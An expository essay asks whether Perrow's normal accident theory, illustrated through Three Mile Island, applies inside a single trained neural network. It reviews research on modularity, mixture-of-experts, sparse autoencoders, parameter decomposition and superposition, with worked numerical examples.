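# Normal accident theory and the inside of a single trained neural network

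## Perrow's theory and the basic facts about a trained network

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He traced such accidents to two properties of a system as a whole. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so trouble in one part quickly reaches the next. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw.

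Perrow's examples were power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and the organizations around them. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognizers, is by contrast a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the program does its task. Writers on AI have mostly applied Perrow's theory to larger systems that combine a network with other software, operators and companies. Nobody seems to have worked through systematically whether the theory also describes the inside of a single network. The closest Perrow came was his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), which named software failures among the possible additions to his list of risky systems.

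### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat from the radioactive core to steam generators, where the secondary circuit took up the heat and drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves. Safety systems shut down the turbine and, seconds later, the reactor. A core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so emergency pumps started as designed, but two closed valves blocked the water.

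Pressure in the primary circuit had meanwhile opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room indicated that it had closed, but the lamp showed only whether the valve had power, not whether it was open. Coolant drained out for 2 hours and 22 minutes. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the primary circuit. That level was rising because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. According to the US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

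Perrow counted four failures: the lost cooling flow, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading lamp. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of them alone. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), an early statement of the theory, Perrow called their combined effect "negative synergy" and wrote that in such a plant "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". He explained the accident by the way the failures combined, and gave little weight to what started the chain.

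The four did not contribute equally, though. Perrow himself noted that the closed valves were reportedly not an important cause, and an operator opened them after eight minutes. The reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, gave a much simpler account, in which one valve failed and the operators then broke procedure. Perrow replied by citing an earlier case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck in 1977 and the operators also cut back the emergency water. For months afterwards, the builder's own experts could not agree whether that was a mistake, so it is hard to blame the night shift for getting it wrong among a hundred alarms.

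### Levels, incidents and accidents

To say what counts as an accident, Perrow divided a system into four levels. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a course text from Ohio University, gives his examples from a nuclear plant:

- A part is the smallest item, such as a valve or a meter.
- A unit is a collection of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator.
- A subsystem consists of several units. The secondary cooling subsystem includes the steam generator, the water purifier, pumps and piping.
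- The system is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

Perrow calls an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or a unit, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) quotes his 1999 definition, which adds that an accident damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's present or future output. Safety devices often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so how they behave frequently determines whether an event becomes an incident or an accident.

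A component is an item at any level below the whole system that has its own identity and function. An engineer can describe it separately, and it can fail separately. Perrow used the word broadly to cover design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment (DEPOSE), so a badly written manual counts as a component failure just as a cracked pipe does.

Perrow classifies accidents by how their failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more components fail and the consequences follow "in an anticipated sequence". A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both types begin with the failure of some part and can kill people, but designers and trained operators could have expected what came next only in a component failure accident.

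System accidents are rare on this definition. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that 90 percent described incidents rather than accidents. He thought perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. In the purest case nobody does anything seriously wrong, and Perrow did not apply the term to most of the famous disasters. He wrote in the encyclopedia entry that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* were not true system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

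A complex, tightly coupled plant can also have an ordinary component failure accident. Perrow put the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in this class. A piece of zirconium sheet, a late safety addition that did not appear on the blueprints, tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. To show that a system accident has happened, one must therefore show the unexpected interaction itself, not just that the system is complex and tightly coupled.

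### Interactive complexity

Perrow used "linear" and "complex" primarily to describe interactions, and applied them to systems only by extension. A linear interaction is part of the expected sequence of production, or is at least easy to see. For example, if a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator knows at once what will follow. A complex interaction is one that operators cannot immediately see or understand, and that either nobody intended or somebody intended long ago but the operators have forgotten.

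Linear interactions make up the great majority in every system. The Ohio review puts the contrast at perhaps 90 percent linear interactions in the systems prone to system accidents, against 99 percent in the others. Sophistication has little to do with it. The 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* treats the building of F-16 fighters as linear, however intricate, and universities as complex. These are the marks by which he recognized a system with many complex interactions:

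- **Proximity.** Components that have no business with each other lie close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to fall where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil.
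- **Common-mode connections.** One component serves several functions, so a fault in it disturbs all of them. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another. This saves fuel, but when the heat exchanger fails, the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.
- **Feedback loops.** The effects of a change come back to the place where it began. At Three Mile Island less cooling water meant more steam, the steam raised the level in the pressurizer, and the operators took the higher level as a reason to drain off more water.
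- **Indirect information.** Operators infer the state of the system from something else, as they inferred the water over the core from the level in a different tank.
- **Limited understanding.** Nobody fully knows how some of the processes work. At one chemical plant the start-up procedure assumed that lowering the fuel gas pressure would always lower the temperature at the exit. Engineers learned after an accident that over part of the range it did not.

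Perrow's full list also includes interconnected subsystems, interacting controls, and few possible substitutions. Designers often accept these features because they save money. For example, a heat exchanger shared between two processes costs less to run than two heaters.

The last mark is most common in what Perrow called transformation processes, such as chemical reactions and nuclear fission, which change their raw material instead of assembling it. He wrote that with many of these processes "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why".

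### Tight coupling

Coupling concerns what happens once something has gone wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a tightly coupled system as one in which each part has close links to many others, so that a change in one can rapidly alter the rest. A loosely coupled system can absorb the same disturbance. Perrow's marks of tight coupling are these:

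- **No delay is possible.** The process runs at its own pace and cannot stand by while somebody thinks. The steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 in other designs that Perrow's 1981 article mentions.
- **The sequence is fixed.** Step B must follow step A.
- **Only one method reaches the goal.** A car maker can contract out a subassembly or change a material. A hydroelectric dam has far fewer alternatives.
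- **There is little slack** in supplies, equipment or people. The process has to go just right or it does not go at all.
- **Substitutes and buffers are few,** apart from the ones that designers put in beforehand.

The final item matters most for recovery. In a loosely coupled system people can improvise. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a decision that looks mistaken. Recovery in a tightly coupled plant depends mostly on the backups its designers thought of, though the staff at Three Mile Island kept the coolant moving for a time with two pumps not built for the purpose. One failed fairly quickly and the other lasted for days.

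### The chart

Perrow plotted the two properties on separate axes of a chart. Interactions range from linear to complex, and coupling ranges from loose to tight. The table shows one example near each corner of the chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Universities |

Perrow wanted two scales because a system can have unexpected interactions without fast-spreading failures, or the reverse. When part of a dam gives way, the failure can bring down the rest and nobody can stop it, but people understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but they rarely do lasting damage because people have time and room to fix the problems. Only systems in the same corner as nuclear plants combine unexpected interactions with failures that spread quickly. Their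 operators need time to work out what is happening, but the process moves too fast. Perrow held that accidents in these systems are inevitable, and he called them "normal" for that reason, however rare they are.

In his 1981 article, Perrow had not yet separated the two scales and used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as names for the same thing. Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. The dam counts against treating this as a general rule. Still, each added link between parts gives unplanned effects another path to spread, so the two properties will often increase together.

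Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft apart. A system's position therefore reflects how people have arranged it at a given time. Perrow assigned the positions by judgment, without a formula.

### What a neural network is

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. The input, a picture or a piece of text, first becomes a list of numbers. A neuron, the smallest computing element, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum alone. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons stand in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. For a simple layer the whole operation is

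h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b a list of constants (usually counted among the weights), f the simple function and h the list of activations that goes on to the next layer. Large language models use more elaborate layers, some of which combine information from different places in a text, but they too consist of weights and activations.

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. The weights stay the same throughout, and the activations vary with the input. A language model's forward pass ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

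The weights come from training. They start out random, and the network's first outputs are worthless. A formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the wanted ones on a batch of examples. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

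new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The number η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a large model repeats it over a vast number of examples to adjust billions of weights. In fine-tuning, an engineer uses the same procedure to continue training a trained network on a smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or a different manner.

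A single neuron is enough to show the mechanics. Suppose it has two inputs with weights 3 and −1, no constant term, and a function that turns negative sums into zero. For the input (1, 2), the sum is 3 − 2, so the output is 1. For (2, 1), the output is 5. For (1, 4), the sum is −1, so the output is 0. Now suppose someone trains the neuron to output 2 for (1, 2), using only that example, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η = 0.05.

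| | Weights | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 and −1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| After one step | 3.1 and −0.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| After two steps | 3.15 and −0.7 | 1.75 | 5.6 | 0.35 |

Training moved the output in the third column toward 2, as intended. It also changed the output for (2, 1), which was not in the training set. The output for (1, 4) stays the same after the first step, although the hidden sum rises from −1 to −0.1, and then changes after the second step. This one-neuron example shows that such side effects can occur without any error in the arithmetic. It does not show how large they are in a real network, where millions of other weights may offset them.

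Engineers choose the number and type of layers in a network, the number of neurons in each layer, the training examples, the loss and the step size. They do not decide which neurons will handle French grammar and which will handle arithmetic, or whether separate neurons will handle them at all. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and any division of labor among the neurons is a by-product that researchers have to discover afterwards. Fermi's zirconium sheet was alarming because one item was missing from the blueprints. A trained network has no blueprint of functions at all, so its owner can read every weight exactly and still not know what any of them is for.

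This makes a network resemble Perrow's transformation processes more than his assembly lines, though Perrow did not make this comparison himself. It also leaves open what in a network would correspond to his parts, units and subsystems.

Perrow's theory has to be applied to a network separately while it runs and when someone changes its weights. While the network runs, its weights are fixed, and the theory concerns how the activity of one group of neurons affects the others between input and output. When someone changes the weights, the theory concerns how a change meant for one behavior alters the rest, as training on (1, 2) altered the answer for (2, 1). Nuclear plants also have periods of operation and maintenance, but replacing a valve does not reshape a pump in the next building, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight at once. A network might therefore absorb a disturbance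 during a forward pass but lose an old skill when it is trained on a new one, or the reverse.

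## Whether a trained network divides into parts

A system accident requires several failures, each in some component. In a nuclear plant, the drawings identify the components. A trained network has no such plan, so it is an open question whether its layers, neurons or connections, or any grouping of them, are components in Perrow's sense.

### What a component needs

Nobody doubts that a valve is a component, but with the pieces of a network one has to check. To the identity, function and separate failure that define a component, the list below adds a boundary, because Perrow's line between incidents and accidents depends on how far the damage spreads:

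- Identity: different engineers can pick out the same item and find it again later.
- Function: somebody can state what the item does for the system.
- Separate failure: the item can stop working while the rest carries on, at least for a while.
- Boundary: trouble can leave the item only by a few known routes.

Chen and Crilly, in *Modularity and Complexity*, set much the same requirements for a module. Engineers must be able to treat the group of elements as one unit, match it one-to-one with a function, and describe how it interacts with everything else. Perrow does not require the one-to-one match. He counted a heat exchanger shared by two chemical processes as a component, even though serving both made it dangerous. An item can therefore have two or three functions and still pass the test of function, as long as someone can list them.

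### Weights, neurons, heads and layers

An engineer can identify a single weight exactly and change it alone, but the weight has no function of its own, which makes it more like a grain of metal in a valve than like the valve. In the one-neuron example, no one could describe what the weight of 3 did without mentioning the other weight and the inputs.

A neuron is a better candidate for a part, because an engineer can switch it off and see what happens. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, since networks store more features than they have neurons (superposition, which the next section explains). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, attention heads and whole layers do not always match individual computations that a person can interpret.

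A single behavior in a language model can be spread across several attention heads, which for a time looked like promising candidates for separate parts. Language models contain attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens (words or word fragments), and each of these layers has several heads working in parallel. Researchers have named some heads for what they do. A "previous token head", for example, draws mostly on the token just before the current one. Bushnaq and colleagues found such a head in a small model with four layers and six heads per layer, but other heads attended to the previous token as well. The behavior depended on two pieces of the layer's weights that ran through several heads. When they removed the interaction between those two pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. A fault there would look like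 several heads failing at once. None of the pieces they examined in that part of the layer lay in a single head, though this was one behavior in one small model.

A layer has clear boundaries, since everything enters on one side and leaves on the other. But the computation behind every behavior of the network passes through it, so its function is about as broad as the whole network's.

### Near-decomposability

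If the pieces that engineers build are too small or too broad, some grouping of them might still work as parts. The social scientist Herbert Simon described the kind of grouping needed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its blocks and weak but not negligible between them.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by their average temperatures, not by which cubicles were hot. Perrow's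 operators could manage such a system, because trouble stays in one room long enough for somebody to deal with it.

Simon also had a reason to expect blocks in complex systems. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's watch falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing it. If there is a one percent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Systems with stable intermediate forms therefore get built, or evolve, far sooner than systems without them. This argument does not carry over well to gradient descent, because the network is complete from the start and each training step adjusts its weights together. Whether a trained network divides into blocks therefore has to be measured.

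One measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each block, take the weight of the links that cross its boundary and divide it by the total weight of the links at the block's units. Then add up the results:

n-cut = Σ (link weight leaving block i) ÷ (total link weight at the units of block i)

The total counts a link once for each end that lies in the block, so a link inside the block counts twice. For example, a chain of four units, A–B–C–D, might have links of weight 5 between A and B and between C and D, and a link of weight 1 between B and C. If the chain is split into the blocks AB and CD, the links of unit A add up to 5 and those of unit B to 6, so block AB has a total of 11, of which 1 leaves the block. Block CD has the same figures, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. If the middle link rises to 5, each block has a total of 15, of which 5 leaves, and the n-cut is about 0.67.

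Dividing the n-cut by the number of blocks gives the average share of a block's link weight that leads outside. In the chain, this share rises from 9 percent to 33 percent. A layer makes a poor block by this measure, because in a simple network its neurons link only to neurons in the layers on either side, so 100 percent of its link weight leads outside.

### Blocks in the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for blocks in image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a unit and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and used a standard algorithm to search for a good division into 12 blocks. They measured the division by its n-cut, which is lower when less of the blocks' link strength runs between them. Because any uneven set of weights will show some clustering by chance, they also shuffled the weights within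 each layer, usually 50 times, and computed the n-cut for each shuffled copy.

Their simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and sorted pictures of handwritten digits or of clothing. Some used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The researchers measured each network before and after pruning, which removed up to 90 percent of its weights. Both times, each of the 20 networks trained without a penalty on large weights had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Six much larger published classifiers, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. The last column of the table shows the n-cuts divided by 12.

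| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) | Share of link weight leaving a block, trained and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% and 85% |
| Digits, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% and 77% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% and 68% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% and 35% |
| Inception-V3 (ImageNet) | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% and 24% |

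The effect is reliable but small. Inception-V3 has a low n-cut, but its shuffled copies score almost the same, so the learned arrangement of the weights explains very little of it. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the network's modular architecture, which engineers chose. In the digit networks, most of a block's link weight leads out of the block, even after pruning. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

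The result also depends on the kind of network. After pruning, none of the 40 small convolutional networks (a type designed for images) was more modular than all of its shuffled copies. With one common penalty on large weights, the pruned digit networks were much less modular than chance, with an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies.

Learning seems to produce the blocks. Networks trained on random noise that they could not learn were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, but all ten networks that memorized a smaller set of noise images without dropout were more clustered than theirs. Filan and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanation, that different regions handle different kinds of input. They trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting a lower n-cut than for either set alone. The mixture's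 n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

### Blocks in the function

Strong links do not show what a block does, or whether it does anything in particular. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. Then they gave every weight an on/off switch and trained the switches on one part of the task, with pressure to turn off as many weights as possible. The weights left on are the module for that part. To check that the network depends on the module, one can reverse the switches, which removes only the module, and test the network again.

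In one experiment, networks had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned a separate adder for each sum, whereas an engineer would build one and use it twice. Removing the module for the first sum from a simple feedforward network cut its accuracy on that sum from 100 to 20 percent, while accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94 percent. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps, accuracy after the removal was 2 percent on the first sum and 100 percent on the second.

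These adders are the older literature's best candidates for components. Each has a function and can fail almost independently. Although they are duplicates, neither can take over for the other because each has its own inputs. Duplicates in a plant, by contrast, usually serve as backups. An engineer who repaired a fault in one adder would still have to check the other for the same fault.

The separation was less clean when different functions shared inputs and outputs. In a network trained to add or multiply the same two numbers, the modules for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that overlap depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They warned that the separation might be too weak to stop one function from interfering with another.

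They also found class-specific weights in image classifiers. Removing the weights used for only one of the ten classes sharply reduced accuracy on that class and only slightly reduced it on the others. Without its "airplane" weights, a network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. An operator could have predicted that kind of failure, so it is closer to what Perrow calls a component failure accident than to a system accident.

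Researchers found each of these modules by naming a function and then searching for the weights that perform it. This method cannot list the parts of a network whose functions nobody has already listed. Both groups also studied networks that were tiny by current standards, and Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers.

### Experts

Some large language models have divisions built into them. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts contribute nothing to the output for that token. Engineers can list the experts, delete one or swap it for another, so the experts pass the tests of identity and separate failure. They also have a better boundary than any other candidate.

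It is harder to tell whether the experts have distinct functions. Despite the name, engineers do not assign each expert a subject such as medicine or code, and researchers disagree about what the experts specialize in. An expert can receive text on a subject without doing anything specific to that subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures separately which tokens the router sends to an expert and which tokens the expert's output makes more likely, and counts an expert as a subject specialist only if it is specialized by both measures.

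In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons inside the experts of six models. They used nine groups of texts that differed in subject, language or format, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they scored every neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking into account the weight the router gave its expert, and kept the top 6.25 percent. The neurons kept for two samples from the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different groups and about 6 percent for neurons chosen at random.

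The models have neurons specialized by subject, but these neurons are not cleanly divided among the experts. For each group of texts, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that mattered only to that group. The router favored these experts for that kind of text, but they also served other subjects. On average, 60 to 72 percent of a group's top neurons were also top neurons for at least one other group.

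An expert therefore serves several functions, like the heat exchanger. Removing one would weaken the network on a mixture of subjects, and the operator could not tell which subjects from the expert's name.

### Features and pieces of weights

Since about 2023, much of the search for parts has moved from the pieces that engineers build to candidate features found with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction is a candidate feature. Many of these directions have a clear meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical form, and their functions are often easier to name than those of neurons.

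Sparse autoencoders do not produce one fixed list of a network's parts, because the features they find depend on their random starting weights and on the length of the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model and changed only the random starting weights. With a list of about 131,000 directions for one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed that short lists miss some features, while many entries on long lists are combinations of entries from shorter ones.

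Later work makes this look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that return from run to run carry most of the information the model uses, while each unstable feature matters little on its own. Many of the unstable features seem to be different ways of dividing up the same small group of directions, so the group stays the same across runs even where its members change. But features that match in direction may not be the same part of the network, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that researchers also remove each member of a matched pair and compare the effects on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

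Features describe activations, not the weights that produce them. This matters for Perrow's question, because fine-tuning changes weights, and a list of features does not show which weights to leave alone. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a way to divide up the weights themselves, called parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed it further. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues use writes each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables:

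W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction in the incoming activations (v) and writes one direction in the outgoing ones (u). There can be more terms than the table has rows or columns. The terms are trained to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

A further requirement, close to Perrow's concerns, is that any combination of the terms an input does not need can be removed without spoiling the output, not just all of them together. Suppose two terms push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, which can make both look irrelevant, but removing only one would spoil the output. To catch such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the most damaging combinations of removals.

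They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 terms available, about 10,000 were used, and a typical token required 205. When they trained the decomposition again with between half and four times as many terms available, the number used hardly changed, which suggests that this number reflects the model and not just how many terms were available. They also identified what many terms respond to, such as forms of the verb "to be", and edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

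The decomposition is still a rough copy of the original model. With all its terms in place, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. When the researchers removed the terms marked as unneeded, wholly or by random amounts, performance fell to the level the original had reached after 8 to 27 percent. They also ran longer searches for damaging combinations of changes to these terms. After 20 search steps, the output had moved moderately far from the original (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25 and the output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable. The lack of resistance is still a problem for Perrow's purposes, because an unlucky set of changes to parts that look irrelevant is close to what he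 meant by a system accident.

Scale is another limit. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), the largest model anyone had decomposed this way was this same model, which has 28 million weights, not counting its vocabulary tables. Commercial models have billions. The paper's own method saves computation by recovering only the terms that handle a chosen set of inputs.

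A circuit is a set of features or terms and the connections through which they produce one behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits for closing brackets and for choosing between words like "his" and "her". A circuit has an obvious function, but it is no better defined than its members, and its boundary depends on which contributions the analyst considers small enough to ignore.

### Parts that nobody designed

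The table sets the candidates against the four conditions. The entries are judgments, since none of these studies set out to test Perrow's theory.

| Candidate | Identity | Function | Separate failure | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yes | No | Yes, but rarely meaningful | No |
| Neuron | Yes | Often several unrelated ones | Yes | No |
| Attention head | Yes | Often spread over several heads | Partly | Partly |
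| Layer | Yes | Too broad | No | Clear, but everything crosses it |
| Feature | Partly; varies between runs | Usually | Partly | No |
| Term in a weight decomposition | Good in one small model | Usually | Partly | Weak against bad combinations |
| Circuit | Depends on the cut-off | Yes | Partly | Drawn by the analyst |
| Expert | Yes | Several at once | Yes | Yes |
| Whole behavior | Yes, by description | Yes | Sometimes | Only where its weights are separate |

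Whole behaviors, such as translating French or refusing a dangerous request, largely meet the first two conditions because people define each behavior by what it does. A user can also see one fail while another works. It is uncertain whether anything inside the network separates them. Csordás and colleagues found such a separation between adders, but less of it between operations that shared inputs.

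No candidate component in a large model cleanly passes every test, but the model may still have components. A part need not be designed to be real. Nobody designed the organs of the body, yet a kidney can fail while the lungs keep working. Simon likewise identified groups in a society by observing who interacts with whom, regardless of the official chart. A part that researchers find after training can therefore be real, provided that different analyses find the same one and that damage to it mostly stays inside it.

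Designed parts, however, also let engineers anticipate many of the ways failures could interact, because the engineers chose the parts and know what connects to what. Perrow's two types of accident differ in whether anyone anticipated the interaction. Parts found after training can support the same kind of prediction, as the hand-edited model shows, but only as far as the analysis is complete. An analyst who has accounted for most of a network's behavior may still have missed the connection that matters in an accident.

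The parts that an analyst identifies may also shift with further training, which can change the weights on both sides of a boundary. Zhou and colleagues followed three families of models through training and ranked their neurons by importance. The ranking kept shifting during the main training run, with typical correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive checkpoints. During the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the correlation was above 0.99. This offers some reassurance that important neurons stay important, although a neuron can keep its rank and still change what it does.

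## Interactive complexity: many features in the same neurons and weights

Perrow treats common-mode connections, components with several functions, as a mark of interactive complexity. *Accidents, Normal* lists the opposite, dedicated connections, among the marks of a linear system. Neural networks contain both kinds of component. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

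A polysemantic neuron resembles the shared heat exchanger because switching off either one disturbs every function that uses it. But engineers chose to connect the two chemical processes and showed the connection in their drawings, whereas nobody chose which functions share a neuron, and those functions may be unrelated. In that respect the neuron is more like Perrow's example of proximity, the tanker's adjoining oil tank and pump room.

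### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is geometric. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is usually a direction in that space, and its strength is how far the point lies along that direction. The space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network in superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and each active feature slightly changes the measured strength of others.

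Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network. It squeezes a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, the trained network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

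Polysemantic neurons appeared under the same conditions. In a version with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were present in at least half of the inputs. When they were present in 8 percent of inputs or fewer, every neuron represented several.

### Three features in a plane

Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this works. The activations of two neurons form a plane, and the most even arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart, each one unit long:

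v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activations are h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. To read feature 1, the next layer multiplies h by v₁, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. Doing the same with any two of the directions gives −½, so the reading is

x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

ReLU then turns negative readings into zero. Suppose each feature is on (1) in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, and off (0) in the rest.

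| Features that are on | Readings | After ReLU | How often this number is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 97.03% |
| Feature 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 2.94% |
| Features 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.03% |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0001% |

A single active feature comes through perfectly, because its effect on the other two readings is negative and ReLU removes it. Two active features each come through at half strength. Three cancel completely, so the activations are the same as for an input with no active features.

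Overlapping the three features produces little error when each is rarely on. The alternative of giving features 1 and 2 a dimension each and dropping feature 3 makes an error of 1 whenever feature 3 is on, so its average squared error is 0.01. In the overlapping arrangement, the squared errors add up to ½ when two features are on together and to 3 when all three are. Those cases are so rare that the average is only about 0.00015, roughly 1/66 of the error from dropping feature 3. If each feature is on half the time, the overlapping arrangement is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.50). The two are equal when each feature is on in about 46 percent of inputs.

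Superposition also depends on the ReLU. Without it, one active feature would leave −½ in each of the other two readings, and the average error at 1 percent would be about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in a linear network, however rare the features were.

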